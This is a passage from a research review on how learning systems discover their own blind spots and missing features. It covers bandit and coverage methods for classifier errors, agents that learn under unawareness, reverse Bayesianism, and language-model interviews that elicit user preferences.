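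(share of its labelled examples that were errors) + √(2 ln N / n),

where n is the number of examples labelled in that group and N is the number labelled overall. It samples from the group with the highest score. Suppose a person has labelled eight photos from one group and found four errors, and four photos from another and found one. The first group scores 0.50 + 0.79 = 1.29 and the second scores 0.25 + 1.11 = 1.36, so the next photo comes from the second group, although its error rate is lower. The full formula also gives old answers less weight as a group empties, since each error found leaves fewer to find.

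Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on pet photos, film reviews, objective and subjective sentences, and Amazon reviews, where a classifier trained on electronics was applied to books. They measured how widely the errors were scattered across the groups using entropy, which was 32–37% lower than for random groups of the same sizes.

On the pet photos, the complete method came closer to an ideal search than random sampling or uncertainty sampling did. It also beat two methods that searched for photos unlike the training data, even though those methods had access to that data. Its queries were often about white chihuahuas and brown dogs, which were absent from the training photos, and less often about white cats, which were present.

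The method assumes that confident errors cluster and that the available features can describe the clusters. Lakkaraju and colleagues note that without such features, no algorithm could do better than blind search. The method doesn't use the classifier's uncertainty to choose cases, but it still relies on features that someone has listed.

### How to score a discovery

The bandit method earns the same reward for every error, so it tends to keep sampling from a productive group until that group runs out of errors. *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns* (Bansal and Weld, 2018) illustrates this with a classifier that mistakes some cats for dogs. The first five errors an optimal bandit strategy found were very similar, mostly images of tabby cats near a cage. Five errors from different groups would have taught a user more about what to expect from the classifier.

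Bansal and Weld therefore score a set of discovered errors by how well it covers all the inputs that the classifier is likely to meet:

score = Σ (confidence on input x) × (similarity of x to the nearest discovered error).

Suppose there are ten photos of tabbies near cages and ten of black cats, each with a confidence of 0.9. Similarity is 1 within a group and 0 between groups. Finding five tabbies scores 9, while finding one tabby and one black cat scores 18. Across four datasets, a method designed to maximize this score did 24–46% better on it than the bandit method. The bandit method even did worse than uncertainty sampling, but Bansal and Weld expected this because the bandit method was designed for a different goal.

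Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, object to both approaches. If a classifier is 65% confident in each of 100 labels, about 35 of them should be wrong. Finding those 35 errors shows only that its confidence was accurate. They argue for searching for places where errors are more common than the classifier's confidence implies.

They also found that uncertainty sampling consistently beat Bansal and Weld's method on the coverage score, the reverse of what Bansal and Weld had reported. This might be because Maurer and Bennette drew repeated samples of 1,000 inputs, while the original test sets had up to 5,000. But they identify a real weakness in the score, which rewards an error for lying near high-confidence inputs even if the classifier was unsure about the error itself. A search can therefore score well by collecting many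 easy, low-confidence errors.

Maurer and Bennette's score rewards each error by ln(1 / (1 − c)), where c is the classifier's confidence in the wrong prediction. An error at 65% confidence adds 1.05, and one at 99% adds 4.61. To encourage variety, the score subtracts the average distance from each input to the nearest discovered error. They report that searches guided by this score consistently found overconfident errors better than the earlier methods did. They also found that two of the four classifiers were most overconfident at relatively low confidence, where uncertainty sampling looks, so how much uncertainty sampling misses depends on the classifier.

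### Blind spots from a missing feature

The pet classifier could have used nose shape, but the agents studied in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) lack the relevant feature altogether. One example is a self-driving car trained in a simulator that contains no emergency vehicles. On a real road, the car cannot distinguish a scene with an ambulance behind it from one without. It therefore confidently keeps driving when it should pull over, and more practice in the simulator cannot correct the mistake.

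They define a blind spot as a state in the agent's representation that matches at least one real situation where the agent's action would be unacceptable. One objection is therefore enough to mark a state as a blind spot, but even a hundred approvals do not prove it safe, because the next situation that looks the same to the agent may include an ambulance. This approach uses conflicting answers better than the method of Saisubramanian and colleagues, which averaged them.

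The agent collects feedback on some states and estimates which ones are blind spots, allowing for noise in the answers. It then trains a second model to predict blind spots in states without feedback. When this model flags a state, the agent asks what to do. The agent can ask for help near an ambulance without having a feature for ambulances, if blind spots correlate with something it does represent, such as the size or colour of a vehicle.

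The researchers tested this in two computer games, one a version of FlappyBird in which the player steers a bird between pipes. Some pipes were copper, which made it dangerous to fly high near them, but the agent had no feature for the material. A program that knew the material gave the feedback, so no real people took part. These are the results when it objected only to serious mistakes:

| How the agent learned when to ask | Reward | Share of steps on which it asked |
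|---|---|---|
| It never asked | −316 | 0% |
| Demonstrations, with a check on each difference | −373 | 5% |
| Demonstrations alone | −186 | 23% |
| Corrections while it played | −125 | 14% |
| It always asked | 13 | 100% |

Corrections gave the best trade-off because they covered the states that the agent would reach. A good demonstrator avoids danger, so her demonstrations show little about dangerous states. When the agent treated every difference from the demonstration as a warning, it asked too often but avoided some crashes. Once it also checked whether each of its own actions would have been acceptable, it learned that the early states were safe, stopped asking there and flew high into dangerous states.

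Letting people choose the cases can therefore also leave gaps. In the other game, an agent trained on feedback about randomly chosen states predicted blind spots in unseen states with an F1 score of 0.99 out of 1 when the program accepted only the best action. With corrections, the score was 0.46. But Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that nobody would naturally give feedback on random states.

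### Language models that name the pattern

Newer methods use language models to describe groups of errors in words. In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) have a GPT model list attributes that might cause mistakes, such as an object's pose, the clutter behind it or the image's sharpness. The model tags every photo, and an algorithm then searches for combinations of three tags on which a classifier does much worse than usual. The search found 1,086 such combinations for ResNet18, an image classifier tested on types of bear. One combination covered photos of white teddy bears holding nothing, which ResNet18 confused with polar bears.

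Some of the groups in that count are probably there by chance. The algorithm accepts groups of as few as ten photos if accuracy is at least 20 percentage points below average. If a classifier is right 78% of the time, about one in twenty random groups of ten photos will score this low. A second test is more convincing. Chen and colleagues asked GPT to predict difficult combinations of attributes without any information about the classifier or its errors. Performance on the predicted groups was 18.4% lower than average for classifying images, 27.2% lower for estimating people's poses and 18.0% lower for detecting objects. Language models can therefore suggest where to look before anyone has seen a failure, although GPT built these combinations from attributes already on its list.

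A named pattern may also describe the data without affecting the classifier. In the training data for one task, deciding whether two sentences contradict each other, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests whether a classifier relies on patterns like this. One language model proposes patterns as small programs. Another rewrites sentences to remove a pattern while keeping the meaning, and the researchers measure whether the classifier's prediction shifts. Of ten patterns, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a similar classifier, on six. In a sentiment task, the same procedure found none that the classifier used.

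*ProbeAgent* (2026) extends this kind of testing to language-model agents. It explains a failure, builds new tasks from the explanation and runs the agent on them to see whether the error recurs. Across 22 agent configurations, it produced 536 descriptions of failure modes, and human annotators accepted 90.0% of the descriptions assigned to failures. In one failure mode, the agent finishes a computation but doesn't deliver the output file. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, similarly found that omitted details were among the common errors across 83 models and 35 datasets.

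To measure how many patterns these methods miss, researchers need failures whose causes they already know. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, 2025) took mathematics and health questions sorted by topic or skill and picked out the kinds that a model got wrong at least a third of the time. They gave GPT-4o the wrong answers and asked it what those answers had in common. They rated how well its descriptions matched the known patterns on a scale from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect), and the average scores ranged from 2.9 to 4.5, depending on the model and subject. Descriptions that scored 4 usually captured the pattern well enough to be useful, while those that scored 3 often left out something important.

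Stringham and colleagues also taught 20 people descriptions of another model's strengths and weaknesses, and 18 became better at predicting when it would fail. But the descriptions misled them on some topics. On questions about moral scenarios, their accuracy fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because they applied descriptions that did not fit.

A pattern with no examples in the data cannot turn up in the analysis, as Stringham and colleagues acknowledge. The vocabulary of the describing model sets another limit, which Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, make it possible to state exactly. Their method looks for unexpected associations in models that match images to text. It captions a set of photos, then compares how often each described item appears in the model's top results and in the whole set. A search for "good" among photos of faces, for example, returned too many smiling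 ones. Parent and colleagues show that, on average,

observed difference = (a − b) × true difference,

where a is the chance that the captioning model mentions an item that is present and b is the chance that it mentions one that is absent. A sloppy captioner still gets the direction right as long as a is greater than b. But if it never mentions an item, both chances are 0 and so is the observed difference, however strong the true association. The coffee robot gave no value to questions about distance to the person for much the same reason.

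### From labels to preferences

Some of these ideas should also help a system that asks people what they want. The coffee robot could group the rooms it works in by anything its sensors record, including features missing from its reward, and ask in each group whether its planned path is acceptable, even when it is certain of the answer. If objections clustered in rooms where somebody sat near the path, the robot would have evidence of a gap in its reward. Bansal and Weld's concern applies here too, since the robot would learn less from ten objections about the same chair than from objections in several different rooms.

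People could also choose the cases. The robot could summarise its plan as "keep the cup low and away from the laptop" and ask the user to describe a situation where that would be wrong. This is close to a catch-all question, but a specific rule gives the user something to contradict. It might help with the poor recall that Bond and colleagues found in business students, although none of these studies tested it on preferences.

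The scoring is much harder to transfer. Attenberg and colleagues assume that the truth "would not be in dispute if known", and they pay a worker only after a trusted judge confirms the error. When the question is what a user wants, she is both the player and the only judge. Maurer and Bennette's measure of overconfidence also requires a true error rate to compare with the system's confidence. A user who has never thought about which side the robot's arm should pass her on may say "left" today and "right" tomorrow, and neither answer would necessarily be a mistake. The robot would have to treat one of them as noise, although she may not have formed a preference yet.

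Ravuru and Srivastava come close to this problem when they run the first stages of their method on RewardBench2, a set of preference data for testing reward models. They find patterns that correlate with the answers people preferred and call them spurious. The word "never" clearly should not decide by itself whether two sentences contradict each other. But suppose people tend to prefer answers with numbered lists. Editing out the lists could show whether a reward model relies on them, but whether it should depends on whether people want lists, and some people may decide that only when asked.

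## An agent that asks for a variable it has no name for

Ramakrishnan and colleagues' agent could learn that it had a blind spot near ambulances, but not what it was failing to see. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) describes an agent that infers from contradictions in its experience that it lacks a variable, then asks an expert to name one.

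The agent starts in a condition called unawareness, which means lacking a concept altogether. A robot that is unaware of rain has no belief about it for an observation to change, whereas a robot that is uncertain about rain has the concept but doesn't know whether it is raining.

### An expert who says very little

In Coffee Robot, the smaller of two test problems, a robot has to buy coffee at a café and bring it back to its owner. The robot gets wet if it goes out in the rain without an umbrella. Six binary variables describe the situation: whether the owner has coffee, whether the robot has coffee, where the robot is, whether it is raining, whether the robot is wet and whether it has an umbrella. The robot can move, buy coffee, hand it over or get the umbrella. With 64 states and four actions, there are 256 state-action pairs.

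The agent starts with one variable, whether the user has coffee, and one action, moving. It cannot observe a variable or take an action that it is unaware of.

A simulated expert knows the whole problem and watches the agent, but she does not know what it believes. She gives advice only if at least ten steps have passed since her last advice, a better action was available, and the agent is doing badly. The agent is doing badly if its results fall short of the best possible by more than a tolerance, β (unrelated to the β that measured a robot's confidence in its hypotheses), or if it has gone 50 steps without finishing. She then tells the agent which action would have been better in the last step. If the agent did not know about that action, it can use it from then on.

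The expert does not explain why. A full explanation might list many variables the agent does not represent, while an explanation in the agent's own terms might be false. For example, "When the user has no coffee, get the umbrella" is bad advice on a dry day. By referring only to "the last step", the expert says something true that the agent can still act on, although it may misunderstand her.

### Two contradictions and two questions

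Suppose the robot sets off in the rain without an umbrella, and the expert says that getting the umbrella would have been better than moving. The robot could observe only that the user had no coffee, so it decides to get the umbrella whenever the user has no coffee. Later it gets the umbrella on a dry day, and the expert says that moving would have been better.

To the robot, the two situations were identical, yet the expert ranked the two actions in opposite orders. Since the robot assumes that she is never wrong, it must be missing a variable. It asks

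?λX (X ∈ all variables, and value of X in situation 1 ≠ value of X in situation 2).

The symbols ?λX mean "for which X is this true?" The robot uses them to ask which variable differs between the two situations. The expert names one, such as rain, and the robot can observe rain from then on. The robot gives up its rule about umbrellas but remembers that getting one was better in at least one situation where the user had no coffee.

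Rewards can also show the agent that it is missing a variable. The agent assumes that the current state fully determines its reward. Suppose it earns 1 for delivering coffee while dry and 0.9 for delivering it while wet. If the agent represents only whether the user has coffee, it has received two different rewards for what it represents as the same state, and no reward function over that state can produce both. It then asks the expert which variable, besides those it already knows about, affects the reward. The expert can answer that it matters whether the robot is wet.

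*Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier system for one-off decisions that uses the same two questions. In the main example, an agent grows barley and believes that only yield and protein content matter. When its rewards no longer fit this belief, it asks what else it cares about, and the expert might answer "bad publicity". The answer is true but incomplete, because the agent also cares about avoiding fungus outbreaks.

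### Why the agent can ask without knowing the answer

The agent has no list of possible answers to a question about a variable it does not represent, so it cannot calculate the question's information gain. It asks because it has found a contradiction that none of its hypotheses can resolve.

In its question, the agent describes the missing variable by its relation to things it can already refer to, either two moments in its own history or the reward it received. Similarly, someone with two identical-looking keys, only one of which opens the door, can ask how the keys differ without knowing anything about locks.

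A valid answer must either name a particular variable or be "nothing"; "something" does not count. The expert always has a variable to name, because the agent asks only after a contradiction and its assumptions imply that a contradiction always has a cause. The agent's question also gives her two specific situations to compare, unlike a catch-all question. The comparison might help a person remember the variable, but neither paper tested this on people.

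The agent could instead invent a placeholder and carry on. Innes and colleagues explain that it would later have to work out whether the placeholder was the same as some newly named variable, or delete it if it turned out to be wrong. An unnamed placeholder would also be hard to discuss with an expert.

Each answer introduces at most one new variable, which keeps learning manageable because the number of possible causal structures grows extremely fast with the number of variables. But the variable the expert names may not be the one that explains the contradiction. If the robot was at home in the rain and at the café on the dry day, "location" is a correct answer to its question, and it may need another contradiction before the expert mentions rain.

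### Making room for the new variable

Once the expert names a variable, the agent has to fit it into its beliefs. Bayes' rule cannot do this, so Innes and Lascarides add a second rule.

For each variable, the agent keeps a belief about which other variables influence it. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.8 to the hypothesis that rain alone influences whether it gets wet, and 0.2 to the hypothesis that nothing it knows of does. It then learns about umbrellas. Each old hypothesis splits into a version without the umbrella and a version with it:

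P(version without) = (1 − ρ) × P(old hypothesis)

P(version with) = ρ × P(old hypothesis).

The experiments use ρ = 0.1, which gives these probabilities:

| What influences whether the robot gets wet | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rain only | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Nothing | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Rain and umbrella | – | 0.08 |
| Umbrella only | – | 0.02 |

Rain is still four times as likely to matter as not, whether or not the umbrella matters. The low value of ρ favours simple explanations, but observations can outweigh it. If later trips are a hundred times as probable under "rain and umbrella" as under each of the other three hypotheses, the probability of "rain and umbrella" rises from 8% to about 90%.

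The agent cannot check its earlier trips for umbrellas because it did not observe umbrellas at the time. It could estimate the missing values, but it would have to go through its whole history repeatedly. It could also judge the old hypotheses on all its data and the new ones on recent data alone, but this tends to favour hypotheses judged on less data. Innes and Lascarides have the agent discard its old counts and keep the probabilities it learned from them as a starting point.

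### Coffee, widgets and the missing umbrella

In Coffee Robot, the agent quickly discovered the relevant variables and actions and learned the best policy. A version that forgot what it had learned after every discovery also learned the best policy, but more slowly.

The second problem, Factory, has 774,144 state-action pairs. The agent has to shape, paint and connect two parts to make a product of the right quality. It started with one variable, whether the parts were connected, and four of the 14 actions. It again learned the best policy, and again learned faster when it kept its earlier beliefs.

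An agent does perform worse when it starts out unaware of some variables. Innes and colleagues tested the earlier system on ten randomly generated problems, each with 21 variables and rewards between 0 and 50. In the problem where the system did best, the agent started with two variables and ended up losing 0.34 per decision compared with the best policy. An agent that knew the names of all 21 from the start lost 0.08, and one that ignored every sign of a missing variable lost 1.85.

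The expert's tolerance also affects what the agent discovers. In Coffee Robot, when the researchers raised β from 0.1 to 0.5, the agent learned to deliver coffee but the expert never told it that it could get an umbrella. The expert knew about the umbrella and was fully cooperative, but her rule for giving advice never required her to mention it, because the robot was doing well enough without one and an umbrella would have increased its reward only slightly. A user who puts up with a slightly annoying robot could leave it unaware in the same way.

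An expert who speaks up more often has drawbacks too. In the 2018 experiments, each message took up a turn in which the agent could have acted. With a much less tolerant expert, the agent's total reward in its best problem fell from 70,043 to 48,726, and its final policy was slightly worse.

### What the guarantee requires

Innes and Lascarides prove that the agent's average loss eventually settles at no more than β, whatever variables and actions it starts with. The result is unusually strong for a system with missing features, but it still allows the agent to remain unaware of the umbrella forever, as long as the loss stays within the expert's tolerance.

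The theorem also assumes that the expert is cooperative, never makes mistakes and knows every variable that matters. Most users don't meet these conditions, and neither did the business students who overlooked about half of their own objectives. The theorem further assumes that the expert and the agent communicate in a formal language fixed in advance, and that the agent can observe a new variable as soon as it hears the name. For the coffee robot, hearing the words "distance to the person" would be enough to start measuring that distance.

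With an infallible expert, a single contradiction proves that something is missing. People make mistakes when they answer preference questions, so a contradiction is much weaker evidence. If a user slips one time in ten, she will contradict herself 18% of the time when asked the same question twice, even if the robot has every relevant feature. Users also don't give the robot an exact numerical rating of their satisfaction, so the coffee robot has no direct equivalent of the unexpected reward. Innes and Lascarides leave fallible experts to future work.

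The missing variable also has to cause a visible error. If a colleague always sits right behind the laptop, the robot may never see two situations that look the same to it but call for different actions. The theorem requires every variable to change the best action in at least one pair of otherwise identical states. The agent takes a random action 10% of the time, which helps it reach situations it would otherwise avoid. Random actions are harmless in a simulation, but a household robot that takes them around hot coffee or an open back door could cause the damage it is supposed to learn to prevent.

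### Reverse Bayesianism

The rule for splitting hypotheses follows a principle from economics. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, study how a person's beliefs should change when she becomes aware of new possibilities. In ordinary Bayesian learning, the set of possibilities shrinks as evidence rules some out, whereas discoveries make it grow. When Columbus set out for India, he could consider turning back or losing ships, but Karni and Vierø point out that he could not have considered discovering a new continent.

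The set of possibilities can be built from actions and consequences. Suppose someone can walk with or without an umbrella and can arrive dry or wet. A state specifies what would happen under each action, so there are 2² = 4 states. If she discovers a third consequence, such as arriving with a broken umbrella, there are 3² = 9 states. If she instead discovers a third action, such as taking a taxi, there are 2³ = 8, because each of the original four states splits according to whether the taxi would get her there dry. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) uses "refinement" for splitting existing possibilities and "expansion" for adding new ones.

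Karni and Vierø assume that a discovery does not change how a person ranks two bets, provided that both pay the same in all the new states. They also assume that her attitude to risk stays the same. Together with the standard axioms of expected utility, these assumptions imply that for any two old states s and t,

P(s) / P(t) before the discovery = P(s) / P(t) after it.

If the discovery split the old states, the same holds for the groups of new states that replace them. In the umbrella example, "rain only" and "nothing" keep their ratio of four to one. If "rain only" and "rain and umbrella" count as one group, their combined probability is still 0.8.

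The theorem does not determine how much probability the new possibilities should receive. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory has the same limitation, since it does not determine what a person should believe before seeing any evidence. This is a fair defence of the theory, but anyone who builds an agent still has to choose ρ.

A stronger objection is that a discovery can show that the old ratio was a mistake. After twenty answers, the robot in the first section's kitchen favoured "she likes paths near the laptop" by 43 million to one, because it did not know that the user was avoiding a person. Suppose someone now tells it about distance to the person, and it splits both its hypotheses with ρ = 0.1. The true hypothesis is that she wants the cup away from the laptop and above all away from the person. It comes from the hypothesis the robot had almost ruled out, so it starts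 at 43 million to one against its closest rival, that she wants the cup near the laptop but above all away from the person. Only questions that hold the person's distance constant can separate the two. Each answer to such a question shifts the odds by a factor of nine, so the robot needs eight of them to reach even odds. Three in ten questions in that kitchen are of this kind, so this takes about 27 questions.

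A robot with recordings of the first twenty questions could do much better. It could measure the person's distance in each recording, return to its original belief, split that and apply the answers again. The true hypothesis predicts all twenty answers, while "near the laptop" predicts only fourteen with or without the person, so the robot would favour the truth by about 53,000 to one. Innes and Lascarides rule this out by assuming that the agent cannot observe a new variable's past values. Their agent is less prone to the problem because it asks at the first contradiction, before it is nearly certain of something false. Keeping old beliefs also helped in their experiments. But a robot that treats contradictions as slips could become very confident in something false before anyone names the missing feature.

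Some later theories relax the principle. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) let a discovery rule out possibilities that a person previously took seriously. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) does not require relative likelihoods to stay fixed, and notes that telling someone about a new possibility may also give her information. For example, an expert who mentions rain while explaining two conflicting pieces of advice gives some evidence that rain matters, which the agent's fixed 10% does not reflect.

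Someone who mentions a new possibility may stand to gain from doing so. If a shop's robot asks a customer what else matters in a laptop, a salesman could answer "the extended warranty". *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) acknowledges that people may strategically make others aware of new possibilities. It applies reverse Bayesianism only to possibilities that the newly aware person cannot rule out after considering the other side's incentives. Innes and Lascarides' agent doesn't need this check because it assumes the expert is cooperative.

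### Why "something else" does not suggest a question

A person can suspect that she has overlooked something before she finds out what it is. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) notes that Karni and Vierø's 2013 theory did not cover beliefs about becoming aware of something new, which they added in later work. In related philosophical work, Abner Shimony proposed adding a catch-all hypothesis that none of the others on the list is true.

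The catch-all keeps a system from becoming completely certain of its list, but it does not predict what a user will answer. Calculating information gain requires those predictions, so the designer has to make them up. Suppose the kitchen robot starts with 45% on "near the laptop", 45% on "far from the laptop" and 10% on "something else", and assumes that under "something else" every answer is a coin flip. After the twenty answers, "something else" has risen to 48%. The robot has good reason to doubt its list, much as Bobu and colleagues' robot does when its confidence is low.

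A robot with a catch-all "something else" hypothesis still has no reason to ask about the person. If two paths differ only in how close they come to her, the catch-all gives each path a 50% chance of being preferred, just as the laptop hypotheses do, so asking which path the user prefers still gives the robot 0 bits of information. The question would be useful only if the catch-all predicted that the user would prefer the path farther from the person, and the robot can't make that prediction without representing distance to her.

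In 2016, Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed a version of this idea that does not give the catch-all a single set of made-up predictions. When someone proposes a new hypothesis, it takes its probability from the catch-all, and the ratios between the probabilities of the existing hypotheses stay the same. If the catch-all has 10%, for example, the new hypothesis might take 6% and leave 4% for whatever is still missing. Someone still has to propose the hypothesis before this method can give it a probability.

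Innes and Lascarides' agent has no catch-all, so it needs no invented predictions. But it also gives no warning before the first contradiction, and until then it behaves as though its one variable were the only one that mattered.

### Answers that go beyond the question

People often learn about possibilities they had not considered without first noticing a contradiction. Coenen, Nelson and Gureckis (2018), in *Asking the right questions about the psychology of human inquiry*, review the theory that people choose questions much as a scientist designs an experiment, starting with a set of hypotheses and picking the most useful question, often as measured by information gain. The theory has successfully predicted how people play Twenty Questions and where they look when searching a scene, but Coenen and colleagues object that inquiry "does not always start with an explicit hypothesis space".

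In one of their illustrations, someone wonders why a friend's cat is in a bag. The bag might smell of food, the cat might be hiding from a loud noise, or the friend might have money troubles and want to sell the cat. She can ask a question to test each explanation. Suppose she asks whether there was food in the bag, and the friend replies, "No, her kittens are in there." Her question was meant to test one explanation, but the answer gave her another that was not on her list.

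Innes and Lascarides credit Coenen and colleagues with the point that answers can reveal new hypotheses in this way, and they give a medical example. An agent prescribes a drug, and a senior pharmacologist objects because the patient has a newly discovered genetic trait that makes the drug harmful. The agent may already have learned a lot about the drug without hearing of the trait.

Information gain does not count this benefit, because it averages only over the answers the system expects. A question about food and a question about noise might score the same, even if one is much more likely to prompt the friend to mention the kittens. The benefit also depends on how the user can reply. If the friend could only have pressed "yes" or "no", asking about food would not have revealed the kittens. Merker and colleagues' October robot has a similar limit, because its users can only pick one of two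 paths.

### Learning what a new word refers to

Hearing a new word in ordinary conversation does not enable a robot to recognise what the word refers to. *SECURE* (Rubavicius, Fagan and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem, which Innes and Lascarides set aside. In its main example, a user tells a robot arm to put the two Granny Smith apples in a basket. The robot can find the apples but cannot tell which are Granny Smiths.

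The robot adds the new word to its vocabulary. If it has no information about the word, it gives each object a 50% chance of matching it. With four apples on the table, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of Granny Smiths, or 4 bits of uncertainty. But the user said "the two Granny Smith apples", which implies there are exactly two. Only six possible pairs remain, so the uncertainty falls to about 2.6 bits before the robot has asked anything.

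It can then ask the user to show it one Granny Smith or both, or it can try the task straight away. For each option, it calculates

value = θ₁ × (information gain) + θ₂ × (expected immediate reward).

The robot learns θ₁ and θ₂ from experience. It earns 1 for success and loses 1 for failure, so a random guess among the six pairs has an expected reward of 2 × ⅙ − 1, or about −0.67. Asking to see both apples has a reward of −1, which looks worse. But the answer would remove all 2.6 bits of uncertainty, and the robot could then complete the task for a total reward of 0. The information-gain term lets the robot account for this benefit. Information gain is useful here because the user has already supplied the word, and the robot can list everything the word might refer to.

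Rubavicius and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm with four arrangements of apples, in all 24 possible orders. The robot that asked questions and worked out the implications of what the user said earned an average total reward of 0.47. One that asked questions but ignored the implications earned −3.45, and one that learned only from corrections earned −3.70. At the start of each task, however, the first robot recognised the named objects about as well as the corrections-only robot (F1 scores of 52% and 51%). Over so few tasks, its advantage seems to come mostly from asking before it acted, and less from having learned to recognise Granny Smiths.

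The robot can detect this gap because the user's instruction contains a word it does not know. If she wants apples without bruises but doesn't say so, the robot has no unknown word to ask about. She can correct it when it picks up a bruised one, and corrections can introduce new words. But the robot takes an objection to mean that the object does not fit the description in her instruction. If she says, "No, this is a bruised apple", it learns the word "bruised" but also concludes that the apple is not a Granny Smith.

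## Language models that ask open questions about preferences

Rubavicius and colleagues' robot had to learn the word "bruised" from its user. A language model already knows that word and nearly every other word a shopper might use, so it could ask her about bruises before anyone picks up an apple. It can represent nearly any feature she might care about, but it can still fail to ask about many of them, and some popular ways of choosing its questions give it the same blind spot as the coffee robot.

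*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that language models usually answer ambiguous questions without asking for clarification. Even the Claude models, which asked most often, did so in at most about 5% of cases. Researchers who want a model to interview people therefore instruct or train it to ask questions.

### Letting the model write the questions

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023; revised version 2025) introduced generative active task elicitation, or GATE. In GATE, a language model interviews a user for a few minutes, and a model then uses the transcript to predict the user's decisions. The interviewer writes each question after reading the conversation so far, rather than choosing from a list of features or a pool of examples, and the user can answer at any length.

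| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Edge case to judge | Is user.name@123-example.com a valid email address? |
| Yes or no | Is it ethical to steal bread if you can afford it but the shop is closed? |
| Open-ended | What hobbies do you enjoy, and why? |

The researchers tried these questions on three tasks. One was to predict which of 16 newspaper and magazine articles a person would want to read. Another was to predict in which of 28 situations she would find it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. In the last, she judged whether 54 strings looked like valid email addresses, which follow many odd rules that most people only partly know.

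In a preregistered study, 388 people each did one task with one method. They spent up to five minutes explaining their preferences and then judged the test cases themselves. GPT-4 asked the questions and predicted their judgments. For comparison, some people wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead of answering questions. In the reading task, others rated real articles, which the system picked either at random or by cycling through 15 groups of similar articles.

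The score was the probability that GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer. If GPT-4 gave a 0.8 probability that someone would read an article, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when the person said no. Li and colleagues measured the area under the curve of improvement in this score over time, which is larger when a method learns quickly. A method that gains 0.10 immediately and stays there for five minutes gets an area of 0.50, while one that climbs steadily to the same level over those five minutes gets 0.25.

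On this measure, open-ended questions beat every alternative to GATE in the reading and email tasks. In the moral task they did about as well as written paragraphs. People found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less so. The advantage was partly speed, since the final scores did not always differ significantly. GATE's predictions improved quickly and then levelled off, perhaps because the model ran out of useful questions or because people's remaining choices were hard to predict from any conversation.

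### Points the user had not considered

The people who wrote paragraphs overestimated how much they had covered. In the reading task, they rated their coverage at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test articles and 3.9 afterwards. In the moral task, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. One person wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu". Like the business students who overlooked half their objectives, these people recognised gaps they had not found by themselves.

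Li and colleagues also asked people how much the chatbot had raised aspects of their preferences that they hadn't previously considered. Ratings for GATE were higher in the moral and email tasks than in the reading task, probably because edge cases are less obvious in the first two. This is direct evidence that a model's questions can go beyond what a user would mention unprompted. But the ratings are self-reports, and they don't count the points that neither the user nor the model raised. Researchers have measured such missed points in interviews about software.

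Some new points came from the answers. In one transcript, GPT-4 asked about someone who cannot find work and steals bread from a large corporation to feed their family. The user had no problem with that, but would object if the motive were revenge on the corporation. The question had not mentioned revenge; the user's answer introduced it, as with the friend whose cat had kittens.

The test cases limit which missed preferences can affect the scores. Users judged each article from its source, title and a one-paragraph description. If a user refuses to read anything behind a paywall and GPT-4 never asks about this, her score would not suffer, because the descriptions gave her no reason to think about paywalls.

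An interview can also make people too confident in it. Handa and colleagues found that people who answered comparison questions written by GPT-4 alone at first felt the questions covered their preferences well, but lowered their ratings significantly after seeing test articles. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how such an interview affects what people do next. In it, 180 people received recommendations for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment, and two of every three recommendations broke a requirement stated in the brief. Half the participants first answered two clarifying questions.

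Those who had answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied. They also spent less time checking and accepted more recommendations unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to miss a fault in a part of the decision that a question had addressed. Their recommendations were also personalised, so the questions alone may not explain the effect. Still, if people check less for requirements they can read in a brief, they will probably not look harder for ones nobody has mentioned.

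### When an interview stays on one subject

A model that is free to ask any question may keep returning to the same topic. In early trials, Li and colleagues let people converse freely with the model, which sometimes repeated itself or strayed from the task to follow up on the user's latest remark. They then restricted the model to one kind of question at a time. For the reading task, they also told it to "go for breadth rather than depth".

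Mixtral, an open model tested with the same prompts, got stuck on one topic anyway. A user mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction, and Mixtral asked about emergency planning, food storage and water purification. More than ten turns later, the user asked to talk about running instead. Mixtral then asked whether running could build resilience for emergencies. Yet across all users, Mixtral performed about as well as GPT-4, so a good average can hide an interview that missed most of what a particular person cares about.

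GPT-4 had related problems in Handa and colleagues' study, despite a similar instruction to seek breadth. One participant complained that the chatbot seemed to have "its own 'agenda'", and another said it kept asking exactly the same question. *Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general bias in which short interactions favour the dimensions that come up early or stand out, and leave others unexplored.

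### Ten features, fixed before the first question

A separate calculation can make an interview more systematic by choosing the questions, while the language model still supplies the vocabulary. OPEN, Handa and colleagues' news recommender, works this way, using ten features that GPT-4 lists at the start. GPT-4 also ranks the features by importance, and the ranking sets how uncertain the system is about each feature's weight. The scale of this uncertainty falls by 0.12 with each place in the ranking, from a little over 1 for the top feature to nearly 0 for the last.

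GPT-4's ranking of what typically matters therefore affects both which features make the list and how soon questions about them come up. A feature near the bottom starts with a weight almost fixed at zero, so a question about it is expected to yield little information. A reader who cares mostly about that feature may wait a long time before being asked about it.

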